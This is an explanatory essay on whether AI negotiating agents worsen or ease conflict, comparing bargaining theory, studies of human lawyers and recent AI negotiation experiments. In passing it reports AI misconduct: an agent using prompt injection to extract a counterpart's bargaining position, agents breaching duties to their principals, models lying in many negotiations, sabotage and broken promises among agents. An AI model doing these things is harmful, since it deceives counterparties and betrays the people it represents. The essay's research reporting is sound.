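# Whether AI negotiators amplify or dampen conflict between the people they represent

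## What does it mean for an AI negotiator to amplify or dampen a conflict?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its principal. It runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and works from written instructions. In 2022, Walmart adopted an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Sometimes the other party has an AI negotiator too, and the two agents trade messages and offers until they agree or one walks away.

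Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an everyday case. Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became a written prompt for their agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging platform, without being able to ask the employees for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards handed over the actual goods.

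A prompt of this kind is a simple mandate, a principal's instructions to its negotiator about what to seek, what it may concede, and when it must ask the principal. Little was at stake in that market. Two firms in a contract dispute, or two states in a border dispute, also have partly conflicting and partly overlapping interests, but they have far more to lose if the talks go wrong.

### Limits, zones and joint gains

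Each party to a negotiation has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept before walking away, which depends on what it can get without a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by language models, uses a sale in which the seller will take no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. The zone of agreement, the set of deals that respect both limits, is any price from $225,000 to $235,000. Every price in that range leaves the two parties together $10,000 better off than no sale, and the price determines how they divide that gain.

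The same thing happened with a broken folding bicycle in Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran several times with different models. The bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model sold it and for $38 when a weaker one did. That moved $27 from one colleague to the other. If both prices lay between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, the total gain from the trade was the same.

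With more than one issue on the table, the joint gain itself can grow or shrink. Suppose two partners are closing a shop and have to divide its stock (issue A) and its customer list (issue B). Party 1 values all of A at 70 points and all of B at 30. Party 2 has the reverse priorities. Half of an issue is worth half its points, and if the partners reach no deal each ends up with 20. The best total they can reach is 140, against 40 without a deal, so the largest possible joint gain is 100. The joint gain share is the part of it that they realise:

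joint gain share = (party 1's points + party 2's points − 40) / (140 − 40)

| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total | Joint gain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse (no deal) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0% |
| Split both issues in half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| Each takes the issue it values more | 70 | 70 | 140 | 100% |
| Each takes the issue it values less | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20% |
| Party 1 takes A and two thirds of B | 90 | 23 | 113 | 73% |
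| Party 1 takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60% |

Each party gains 20 points by trading issues instead of splitting each one equally, so the equal split wastes 40 points, though it looks fair. The trade is a Pareto improvement on the split, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A deal that creates joint gain by giving each party more of what it values most is an integrative deal.

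A delegate acting in good faith can still trade the wrong way round, as in the fourth row, if it has misread its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, an agent that had chatted with its person for five minutes ranked pairs of books in that person's order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

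In the last row, Party 2 gets 0, well below its limit of 20, yet the joint gain share is 60%, the same as for the even split. The figure therefore means little unless the deal also meets both parties' limits. It also assumes that a point matters as much to one party as to the other. Experimenters can arrange this with money, but it may not hold in real disputes.

### Compared with what?

An AI negotiator amplifies a conflict if it leaves the principals with a more damaging one than they would have had negotiating for themselves, and dampens it if it leaves them with a less damaging one. The same result can therefore count as either, depending on what the principals would have done on their own. If the two shopkeepers would have split everything evenly by themselves, delegates who do the same have changed nothing, and delegates who deadlock lose them 60 points of joint gain. If the shopkeepers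 were no longer speaking and would have deadlocked, the even split is a large improvement.

Two people who negotiate the same dispute twice, once with AI and once without, carry over what they learned the first time, so researchers compare similar groups instead. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each with private values for the colours. Groups without AI help realised 0.537 of the largest possible joint surplus, and simulated groups made up only of AI agents realised 0.595. When players could hand their turns to an AI delegate, the group's share was 0.084 higher than the human baseline, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of assistance.

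This comparison is about as close to the right baseline as such experiments come, but it is imperfect. The people without AI came from an earlier study, and although Zhu and colleagues matched its recruitment criteria, pay and interface, they tested different people at a different time. Also, about a third of the players who could delegate never let the AI make a proposal, so the 0.084 measures the effect of having a delegate available rather than of using one.

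Plenty of studies have no human baseline at all. Project Deal cannot tell us how many deals the 69 employees would have struck by talking to their colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, compares its agents with the theoretical equilibrium of the bargaining game, on the grounds that what matters is whether they advance their principals' interests and not whether they bargain like people. That is a sensible test of competence. For the question of amplifying or dampening it supplies only half of what is needed, because a delegate that falls well short of the optimum may still do better than its principal would have. (A principal who would otherwise hire a lawyer or a broker has a second baseline to consider, namely what that human representative would have achieved.)

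### Four measures

A conflict can do harm in several ways, and four measures cover most of them: the agreement rate, the joint gain share, the damage done during the negotiation, and the parties' willingness to deal with each other again.

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course bargained with AI agents in two exercises, a sale and a hiring negotiation over several issues, and about 92% of the sessions in each ended in a deal. A rate that high can hardly distinguish a good negotiator from a mediocre one. A deal can also be bad for the person the agent represents. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested language models in 1,764 consumer bargaining scenarios and checked whether each agent had kept its duties to that person, such as respecting their consent. The agent had breached at least one duty in 48%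 of the agreements reached, and this share ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the model.

The joint gain share measures what the agreement rate misses, but two groups can reach similar shares by bargaining very differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people reached 59% of the theoretical maximum in a trading game and language-model agents reached 62%, although their bargaining behaviour differed substantially.

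Damage on the way is whatever the parties lose during the talks, including fees, delay, threats they carry out and sabotage. (Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports sabotage among Claude agents.) This damage reduces the gain. If the shopkeepers reach the ideal trade only after losing 25 points each in the fight, they finish with 45 apiece, less than a quick and unimaginative split would have given them.

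Willingness to deal again matters whenever the parties will meet again, as suppliers, neighbours and states generally do. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Most participants in Project Deal said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though they were volunteers from an AI company negotiating over small sums.

A delegate can improve one of these measures and worsen another. Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents. Agents with warm prompts, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often and left the other side more satisfied, but claimed less for themselves in the deals they reached. Agents with dominant prompts got more out of each deal but created less joint value. The agent that claimed the most used prompt injection, hiding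 commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position. It ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its counterparts were.

The trade-off does not always hold. Another prompt, which told its agent to prepare at length before talking, ranked near the top on value created, value claimed and counterpart satisfaction. All of these results came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and they compare prompts with other prompts rather than with people, so I would not rely on the sizes of the effects. But because an agent can do well on one measure and poorly on another, any claim of "better negotiation" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

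### Why a failed negotiation is ambiguous

Suppose the shopkeepers' agents break off without a deal. That outcome has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The agents may have misunderstood each other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes two agents that had to plan projects together while working from incompatible rules. Under one agent's rules, a certain project needed two units of stone and was worth 6 points, while under the other's it needed five units of gold and one of wood and was worth 1. They never cleared this up, so their later proposals had no common basis.

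The agents may also have been right to stop. If each shopkeeper gets 75 points without a deal instead of 20, the two need at least 150 between them, but the best trade yields only 140. There is then no zone of agreement, and any deal the agents sign leaves at least one shopkeeper worse off than no deal would. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for AI negotiators, includes such episodes for this reason.

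The third possibility is that both agents saw the gain but fought over how to divide it. Each shopkeeper's agent might hold out for the 90 points in the table's fifth row, which only one can get. Holding out can be a reasonable strategy rather than stupidity or spite. For example, the seller whose limit is $225,000 might have one final offer to make and think the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $235,000 or $260,000. Asking $235,000 guarantees a gain of $10,000, while asking $260,000 gains $35,000 half the time, or $17,500 on average. The seller does better to ask for the higher price, even though half the time this loses a sale that both sides wanted.

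Telling the other side one's limit would avoid the problem, but in Liu's benchmark, a single sentence disclosing the limit wiped out the entire gain that a rule-based agent had negotiated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces many bargaining failures to this trade-off between asking for more and risking refusal. Commitment, which binds a party to a position it cannot later abandon without loss, can make the refusal final.

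Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure according to the agents' objectives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In one of their experiments, two models had learned different countries' rules for making way for emergency vehicles, so one pulled to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although neither model had anything to gain from blocking the road. Models without that training failed in 2 of 40. The coding agents in *CooperBench* (2026) also miscoordinate, because they withhold key information, break promises and misjudge what their partners are doing.

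Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that leaves a Pareto improvement unused when the parties' interests partly diverge. This is broader than the everyday meaning. The shopkeepers' amicable even split counts as conflict because both could have had 70, while the lopsided 90–23 deal does not, because party 2 can gain only if party 1 loses. Other writers use different terms. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) uses "miscoordination" for licensing deals that self-interested agents fail to reach, which Hammond and colleagues would class as conflict.

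Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict is still useful because the two may respond differently to better models. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict, because it stems from incentives, and greater capability could even make outcomes worse. A misunderstanding between two delegates fits neither category well. Their principals' interests differ but the immediate cause is confusion, so the transcript is more informative than the label.

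### Two opposed hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that AI negotiators dampen conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could consider more possible settlements than people do, monitor whether the parties keep an agreement, or act as mediators. Such a delegate would find the 70–70 trade where two tired and angry shopkeepers would have settled for 50–50 or gone to court.

The opposing hypothesis is that AI negotiators amplify conflict. The selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to adopt AI to gain an advantage over the other, and Hammond and colleagues warn that delegation could increase the speed and scale of conflict. A delegate might follow its instructions rigidly, take its principal's side more strongly than the principal would, or drop the habits that let people concede without humiliation.

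Training may also push agents both to amplify and to dampen conflict. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents that others cannot exploit and that also avoid needless fights, and that nobody yet knows how to balance the two. Both hypotheses can be true of the same delegate, which might find good trades more often than its principal would, but also break off talks more often when the other side insists on the larger share.

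## Do human representatives make conflicts better or worse?

People disagreed about whether lawyers calm or worsen disputes long before they disagreed about AI negotiators. In notes for a law lecture in 1850, Abraham Lincoln urged lawyers to discourage litigation and act as peacemakers. In 1992 Whitney North Seymour, a former United States Attorney, blamed lawyers for the years of wrangling that precede most settlements, arguing that they profit from the delay and control the case. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, quote both men and explain how Lincoln could be right. Two people who cannot trust each other may still be able to cooperate if each hires the right lawyer.

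### How a lawyer can make a promise believable

In their example, Able and Baker dispute how to divide $100, and a judge will divide it based on the information revealed. Each has some information that helps their own case and some that hurts it, and can either disclose everything or hide the damaging part. If one side hides information, the other must spend $15 to uncover some of it.

If both disclose, the judge awards each of them $50. If both hide, the judge divides the money evenly, but each has spent $15 and keeps $35. If only Baker hides, the judge sees all of Able's weaknesses and only some of Baker's, so Baker gets $70 and Able gets $30 but has already spent $15.

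| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
| Able hides | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

Able gets more by hiding than by disclosing, whether Baker discloses ($70 instead of $50) or hides ($35 instead of $15). Baker faces the same choice. So both hide and get $70 in total, when they could have had $100 by disclosing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

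The two parties could sign a contract promising to disclose, but such contracts often fail because a party can know that the other is cheating without being able to prove it to a judge. A lawsuit also has many stages, and at each one a party could punish the other for cheating at the previous stage. This doesn't help much, because both parties can see roughly when the case will end, and neither has a reason to cooperate at the final stage. Knowing that, neither has a reason to cooperate at the stage before it, and so on back to the beginning.

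Suppose that some lawyers have a reputation for always disclosing, while others, whom Gilson and Mnookin call gladiators, always fight. Each client picks a lawyer and reveals the choice before the case begins. A client who picked a cooperative lawyer and finds a gladiator on the other side can switch at no cost before the case begins, but nobody can switch after that. No cooperative lawyer ends up facing a gladiator, so the $70 and $15 outcomes disappear. Each party gets $50 if both lawyers are cooperative and $35 if both are gladiators. A client therefore loses nothing by first picking a cooperative lawyer, and gains $15 if the other side does the same.

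All of this assumes that the lawyer stays cooperative. Halfway through the case, Able could gain $20 (the difference between $70 and $50) if the lawyer began to hide documents, and would pay the lawyer up to that much to do it. The lawyer will refuse if a damaged reputation would cost more. Cooperative lawyers can charge a premium because their clients come out $15 ahead. If that premium is $5 a case, losing more than four later clients over the betrayal would cost the lawyer more than the $20 Able could offer. Able has only one lawsuit and no later clients to lose, so Able's own promise to disclose is less credible than the lawyer's.

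Someone has to notice the betrayal, and the opposing lawyer is well placed to do so. A litigator who knows the case can usually tell when opposing counsel has started to obstruct, and can warn colleagues without the proof a court would require.

### An experiment with law students

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested part of this theory on 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Over the ten rounds, paired students earned $5 each if both agents always cooperated and $3 each if neither ever did. If one agent always cooperated and the other never did, the cooperating agent's student earned $1 and the other student earned $7. Students could choose an agent that always cooperated, one that never did, or one that followed a mix of moves the student had set in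 advance.

Forty students had to keep the agent they chose. The other 46 played under the rule from the lawyer-choice game, which let anyone who had picked the cooperative agent change agents before play began if their opponent had not picked it too. In the first group, 17.5% chose the cooperative agent, compared with 76.1% in the second. The share of cooperative moves was 39% in the first group and 80.4% in the second.

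The figures for the second group count the students' first choices. Nine of the students who chose the cooperative agent then learned that their opponent had chosen a different one. All nine switched, six of them to the agent that never cooperated. After the switches, 26 of the 46 students (57%) were in pairs where both agents cooperated throughout, and the share of cooperative moves fell to about 64%. The effect is therefore smaller than in the first-choice figures, but still large.

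It is also an effect of the switching rule, because both groups used agents. The experiment therefore cannot show that people cooperate more through agents than face to face. The "lawyers" were fixed strategies that no client could bribe, so Croson and Mnookin assumed the most doubtful part of the theory, that lawyers stay cooperative when clients pressure them. They acknowledge that the experiment tests what follows from the theory's assumptions, not whether real litigation meets them.

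### Where lawyers' reputations survive

Some divorce lawyers in northern California seem to dampen conflict. Mnookin spoke with 20 Californian family-law specialists, and he and an assistant then interviewed five members of the local chapter of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers at greater length. The members all knew one another and agreed on who was a problem-solver and who was a gladiator. When problem-solvers faced each other, they exchanged documents informally and seldom insisted on sworn questioning of witnesses before trial. Several said they turned away clients who wanted a fight.

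Gilson and Mnookin call these interviews only suggestive. The interviews are also hard to interpret because, if clients who want a peaceful divorce seek out peaceful lawyers, some of the peace is the clients' own doing. But the theory requires that clients who would otherwise have fought out of mutual suspicion cooperate because of the lawyers they hired.

Business litigation, by contrast, has become more combative, at least in the opinion of the people who practise it. Fewer than a dozen American law firms had more than 100 lawyers in 1960, and 251 did by 1986. In a larger profession, lawyers meet the same opponent less often, so a good reputation takes longer to build and news of a betrayal is less likely to reach the people who matter. Interviewees described a similar contrast between cities, with divorce practice more combative in Los Angeles and New York than in San Francisco.

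Honest lawyers can also end up fighting by mistake. Most litigators describe themselves as cooperating until the other side stops, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. It won a famous computer tournament in which every player could see exactly what the others had done. In a lawsuit, however, one side may mistake a reasonable objection for obstruction and retaliate, which leads the other side to retaliate in turn. When researchers reran the tournament with occasional misreadings of this kind, a more forgiving strategy won and tit-for-tat finished eighth out of 13.

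How lawyers are paid also affects conflict. Two lawyers who bill by the hour both earn more if the case drags on, and each depends on the other to keep quiet about it. A client who supplies much of a lawyer's income can also demand a fight and get one. Large firms reduce that pressure because no single client is indispensable to them, but it returns if the firm pays lawyers according to the fees they each bring in.

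A lawyer's reputation for cooperation doesn't help, though, if one party prefers to fight. For much of the 1970s, a defendant in New York who owed money paid at most 6% interest on it until judgment, while market rates were 10.5% in late 1974 and had reached 21.5% six years later. The defendant profited from delay, so the dispute was not a prisoner's dilemma and the defendant had no reason to hire a cooperative lawyer.

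### When hiring a lawyer is itself the trap

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, start one step earlier, with the decision whether to have a lawyer at all. They studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Under the state's system of final-offer arbitration, each side proposed a raise and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two proposals unchanged. In 814 cases, the employer won this often:

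| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer has a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Having a lawyer helped a side a great deal if the other side had none, but when both had lawyers, the effects roughly cancelled out. After adjusting for how extreme the offers were, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a union's lawyer raised the pay increase the arbitrator favoured by 2.1 percentage points and an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.5. Legal fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer. A permanent raise is worth so much more than these fees that even a force of five to ten officers could justify hiring a lawyer. Each side therefore had a reason to hire one, but when both did, they paid for an outcome they could have expected without lawyers. Both sides had lawyers in 44% of cases in the first six years and in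 67% in the last six.

Each side chose whether to hire a lawyer, so the side with the stronger case may have been more likely to hire one. Ashenfelter and colleagues concede this, but point to trials elsewhere that offered lawyers at random, for example to tenants facing housing court, and found that having one helped.

Two other limits seem more serious for the question of whether representatives worsen conflict. The data cover only disputes that reached an arbitrator, so they would miss any cases where lawyers helped other towns and unions to settle. The lawyers were also arguing before a third party about a single number, so they had no chance to arrange anything like the shopkeepers' trade of stock for customers, where a good representative could have made both sides better off.

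After reading an early version of this work, Gilson and Mnookin doubted that it described a true prisoner's dilemma. Each side in an arbitration can see whether the other has hired a lawyer and then hire one too, so neither should fear being the only side without one. Exchanging information about lawyers early should remove any remaining risk. Ashenfelter and colleagues reply that proceedings last for months, sometimes more than a year, and that a side gains from every extra hearing at which it alone has a lawyer. They accept that there would be no dilemma without this head start. They have no record of when each side hired its lawyer, so the question remains unsettled.

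They also report figures from a court-run arbitration programme in Pittsburgh, where the trap worked differently. On these numbers, both sides end up paying for lawyers even though only the defendant has a strong reason to hire one first. Plaintiffs recovered 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer. A plaintiff who alone had a lawyer recovered 82%, but would keep only about 55% after paying the customary third. A defendant who alone had a lawyer cut the award from 60% to 24%, so the plaintiff then needed a lawyer too. With lawyers on both sides, the award was 65%, of which the plaintiff kept 43%.

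One finding in the New Jersey data favours lawyers. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers made final offers more than half a percentage point higher than employers without them, which suggests the lawyers talked their clients out of unrealistic positions. The effect disappeared in later years, perhaps because employers had learned what arbitrators would accept, and it never appeared among unions.

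### Agents compared with principals

None of this evidence compares representatives with the same kind of people bargaining for themselves. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, made that comparison in the laboratory. They wanted to explain why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in experiments waste very little of the available gain. They attributed the difference to agents, who conduct most real negotiations, and found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals did. They connected the result to commitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling had analysed decades earlier.

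Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, got a more encouraging result from a simpler game, in which one side proposed a division of money and the other could only accept or refuse. Offers were significantly more generous when proposers had to act through agents hired in a competitive market than when they acted in person. Several earlier experiments had found the reverse. Choy and colleagues conclude that the effect of delegation depends on how much power the other side has to refuse and on the contract between principal and agent. These mixed results, together with the contrast between California's divorce lawyers and New Jersey's arbitrations, are a reason to distrust any general claim that agents make bargaining better or worse.

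### Bargaining in front of an audience

Psychologists have approached the subject through accountability, the need to justify oneself to the people one represents. Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and their colleagues ran experiments in which these people, the constituents, could or could not watch the talks. As Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues (2020), in *From the Field to the Laboratory*, recount in a review of Carnevale's work, negotiators under observation made more threats, argued more and tried harder to raise their own status. Being watched reduced cooperation even when the constituents did not hold their representative to account for the settlement. The wish to look strong was apparently enough, without any fear of punishment. (A representative can also protect a principal's pride, which works in the opposite direction.)

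Men became more contentious when constituents were watching, but women were more contentious than men when there was no audience. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, confirmed that people negotiating alone become competitive when they must answer to constituents, but found that team members shared this pressure, so each felt little responsibility for the result.

Accountability to constituents can change how a deadline affects negotiators. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* studied a negotiation structured like the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. It found that a tight deadline made people less competitive when they bargained for themselves, but did not find the same effect for representatives who answered to constituents. A deadline that would make two principals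 less competitive may therefore fail to do so with their delegates.

What a representative has to justify matters at least as much as who is watching. In the two experiments of *Unfixing the fixed pie*, the researchers told some negotiators that they would have to justify how they negotiated. These negotiators more readily gave up the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and in the face-to-face experiment they reached more integrative agreements. A union encourages toughness when it asks its negotiator how much they got. Asking how they found out what the other side wanted may instead lead to the kind of trade that would have given both shopkeepers 70 points.

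### How far this carries over to AI negotiators

Repeated dealings are the easiest condition to misjudge. A widely used language model takes part in far more negotiations than any lawyer could, but an agent prompted for one sale, like those in Anthropic's Project Deal, has no future clients to lose. It also has no information about past betrayals by the other side unless someone gives it a record.

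It is also unclear what an AI negotiator's reputation would attach to. The agents that Vaccaro and colleagues studied all ran on the same model, but some were warm and others dominant, depending on their prompts, so the other side's choice of model is a poor guide to how its agent will bargain. A principal can also rewrite the prompt between messages at almost no cost, whereas a client who fires a lawyer mid-case must pay another to learn the file. Gilson and Mnookin's argument depends on that cost, which keeps the client from switching to a gladiator once the other side has disclosed information.

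Software could in principle do better than lawyers here. A trading platform might show each party the rules of conduct in the other's prompt and lock them until the talks end, which would make the agents resemble the fixed strategies that the Harvard students chose from. The platform would still have to hide each party's bargaining limit. A model's developer also has a reputation and, like a large law firm, has enough clients to risk displeasing one. But it may conclude that customers want an aggressive negotiator. In 1987 the chairman of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly responded to complaints about its conduct by saying that clients like an aggressive firm.

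AI negotiators have a clear advantage over human representatives on pay. A model does not earn more by prolonging a dispute, although a developer that charges by usage might. In the New Jersey trap, very low fees would give nearly everyone a reason to use an agent, because any advantage over an unrepresented opponent would be worth more than the fee. But the two sides would waste little on fees when their advantages cancelled out. The serious loss would come from the bargaining itself, if agents missed deals that their principals would have made.

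The effect of accountability on AI agents is harder to predict. A principal can read every word its agent wrote, which is closer surveillance than most human representatives face. The agent has no job or standing to protect, so it may lack the human motive for looking tough. But language models learn from human writing, and developers train them partly on people's approval, so an agent might act tough for its principal anyway. Experiments on people cannot settle this, but one could test it by running the same agent with and without a notice that its principal will read the transcript.

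A human representative has some freedom to depart from instructions. A lawyer can tell a client that a demand is hopeless, or decline the case. The agents in Project Deal could not consult their principals. Liu's agents often breached their duties to the people they represented, but that is very different from a lawyer's candid advice to accept a fair offer. A principal who wants such advice from an AI negotiator would probably have to ask for it in the agent's instructions, for instance by telling the agent to stop and report back when the other side's offers suggest that the principal's limit is unrealistic.

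## Do AI negotiators find deals that people miss?

Some AI negotiators do, at least in classroom exercises. When the strongest models of 2025 bargained over a job offer with copies of themselves, they achieved more of the possible joint gain than pairs of trained business students did. Several other models achieved less than the students.

### How a negotiator finds an integrative deal

*PieArena*, the study behind those results, includes an exercise in which an inventor licenses an invention to a firm. The invention will be far more profitable if a regulator approves it, and the inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm is. They negotiate an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only on approval. If, for example, the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 10%, the inventor expects to receive $60,000 from a $100,000 bonus and the firm expects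 to pay $10,000. If the inventor accepts $30,000 less upfront in return for the bonus, the inventor expects to gain $30,000 and the firm expects to save $20,000.

The inventor's agent can find this trade only if it knows the inventor's priorities, since an inventor with debts to pay might want the cash now however likely the bonus is. The agent also has to work out how the firm values the two terms, perhaps by noticing that the firm resists every increase in the upfront payment but hardly argues about the bonus. It then has to offer the terms as a package, because a lower upfront payment alone would leave the inventor worse off and a bonus alone would leave the firm worse off. Once the parties have a provisional deal, they can keep looking for a change that both prefer with little risk, because either party can insist on the deal they already have.

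A language model ought to be good at comparing packages of terms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had agents bargain over a car's price, its delivery date and six terms with fixed options, such as colour and warranty. Those six terms alone allow 810 combinations. People get tired of comparing so many options, or irritated with the other side, and settle for something adequate. MIT Sloan, a business school, notes that AI agents can follow the standard advice to prepare carefully, and can do so with unusual consistency over thousands of negotiations.

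It is less certain that the agent knows its own principal well. In Anthropic's Project Swap, missing information about the employees was the main thing that held the market back. Learning the other side's priorities is also hard if both agents keep their principals' priorities private. An inventor who admits to needing cash makes a good trade easier to find, but the firm can then demand more in return for the cash.

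### Models against business students

PieArena tests the later steps, because every negotiator gets a private score sheet that states its priorities and its limit. Its main test of joint gain is a job-offer negotiation, in which a recruiter and a candidate settle the salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits in at most six rounds of messages. Their interests conflict on some terms and coincide on others. Twenty-three pairs of MBA students negotiated the offer at the end of a negotiation course. Each of 13 models played both roles in two sets of 20 negotiations, one unaided and one with software that made it keep notes on the other side's preferences and set goals for each round.

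| Negotiators | Joint gain share, unaided | With note-taking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87% | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

Without the extra software, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, and six did significantly worse. Those six included Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, so strong general ability did not guarantee a good result. With the software, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse. GPT-5's results barely changed, presumably because they were already close to the maximum.

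This is better evidence than most studies offer, because the students and the models faced the same exercise, but it probably overstates the models' performance a little. PieArena began with 326 candidate models and kept only those that passed several tests, including completing this same job negotiation. The averages also leave out runs without a verified agreement. Grok 4 had two such runs out of 20 unaided ones, and counting them as zero would lower its average from 94% to 85%. Some of the missing agreements may reflect recording errors instead of an impasse, since both agents had to submit matching records of the deal.

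The students were also a demanding baseline, because they had just spent a term learning to negotiate, which most principals have not. But they had no relevant history with each other, which made them an easier baseline in that respect, and so the exercise could not test whether a model's patience helps when two people are furious.

PieArena also had students bargain directly against GPT-5. In a negotiation over the price of a small property, GPT-5 took 60% of the gain and the students took 40%. In a second job negotiation, after the students had been coached on how to trade across issues, they took 54%, which was not significantly different from an even split. These results show how the two sides divided the gain, but not whether a student and an AI negotiator together find better deals than two students would.

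The models differed in how honestly they reached their deals. PieArena used another language model to flag lies, and found them in about 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's negotiations with other models but only 11% of Grok 4's. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in those over price alone, perhaps because the other side cannot check claims about costs or rival quotes.

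Grok 3 calculated its payoffs correctly only 15% of the time when it bargained with other models, yet with the planning software it realised 96% of the joint gain in the job-offer negotiation. Evidently a negotiator can find a good trade by knowing roughly which terms matter to each side. Someone who relies on the agent to check a contract's value would still want it to calculate correctly.

### Knowing the other side's priorities is not enough

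Cosentino and colleagues used their car sale to examine which step the weaker models were getting wrong, with the model Qwen3-235B as both buyer and seller. They gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and read the agents' written reasoning. By midway through the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct.

The agents mostly failed to use this knowledge. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the buyer didn't pay more in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer had given way. The price depended much more on the first figure anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

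Information about the other side's priorities even seemed to hurt the side that received it. When only the seller had this information, the seller's average score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal. The seller tended to concede what it knew the buyer wanted.

That serves the seller's principal poorly, but it isn't necessarily bad for joint gain. When both agents had the lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their deals left less room for a Pareto improvement. An agent that concedes too readily can still make concessions that increase the joint gain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found a similar tendency in GPT-4o, which made concessions to get its proposals accepted, whereas people traded within the limits of what they thought was fair. The principal of such an agent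 may avoid a fight by giving up too much.

The same result suggests that keeping their priorities secret hurt buyers, since those whose priorities the seller knew got better deals. However, 22% of those talks ended without a deal, compared with 13% when neither side had a list. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If so, counting the failed talks as zero eliminates the buyers' advantage. A more skilful seller might also exploit the buyers' priorities instead of accommodating them, as this one did.

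Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the missing step by requiring each agent, before every offer, to name something it would concede and something it wanted in return. The deals came no closer to efficiency, and among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. I would put little weight on that rise, because two batches of 100 talks, run identically without the lists or the template, had failure rates of 13% and 5%. But the lack of improvement is informative. A good swap in one message is of little use if the agent ignores it in the next. PieArena's software kept a running record and a plan from round to round, which may be why it worked better, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

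### Where value goes in a supply contract

The agents in PieArena had private preferences but could reach a good deal by trading terms. In a supply contract, one party often knows something that determines how large the deal should be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* studied this case with nine models and 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. In most of the experiments, the seller knows only that both levels are equally likely. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

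Each unsold unit or missed sale costs $30, so the best order equals average demand. That is 80 units when demand is high, for a joint profit of about $2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, for about $960. Ordering 60 units would reduce those profits to about $1,795 and $595.

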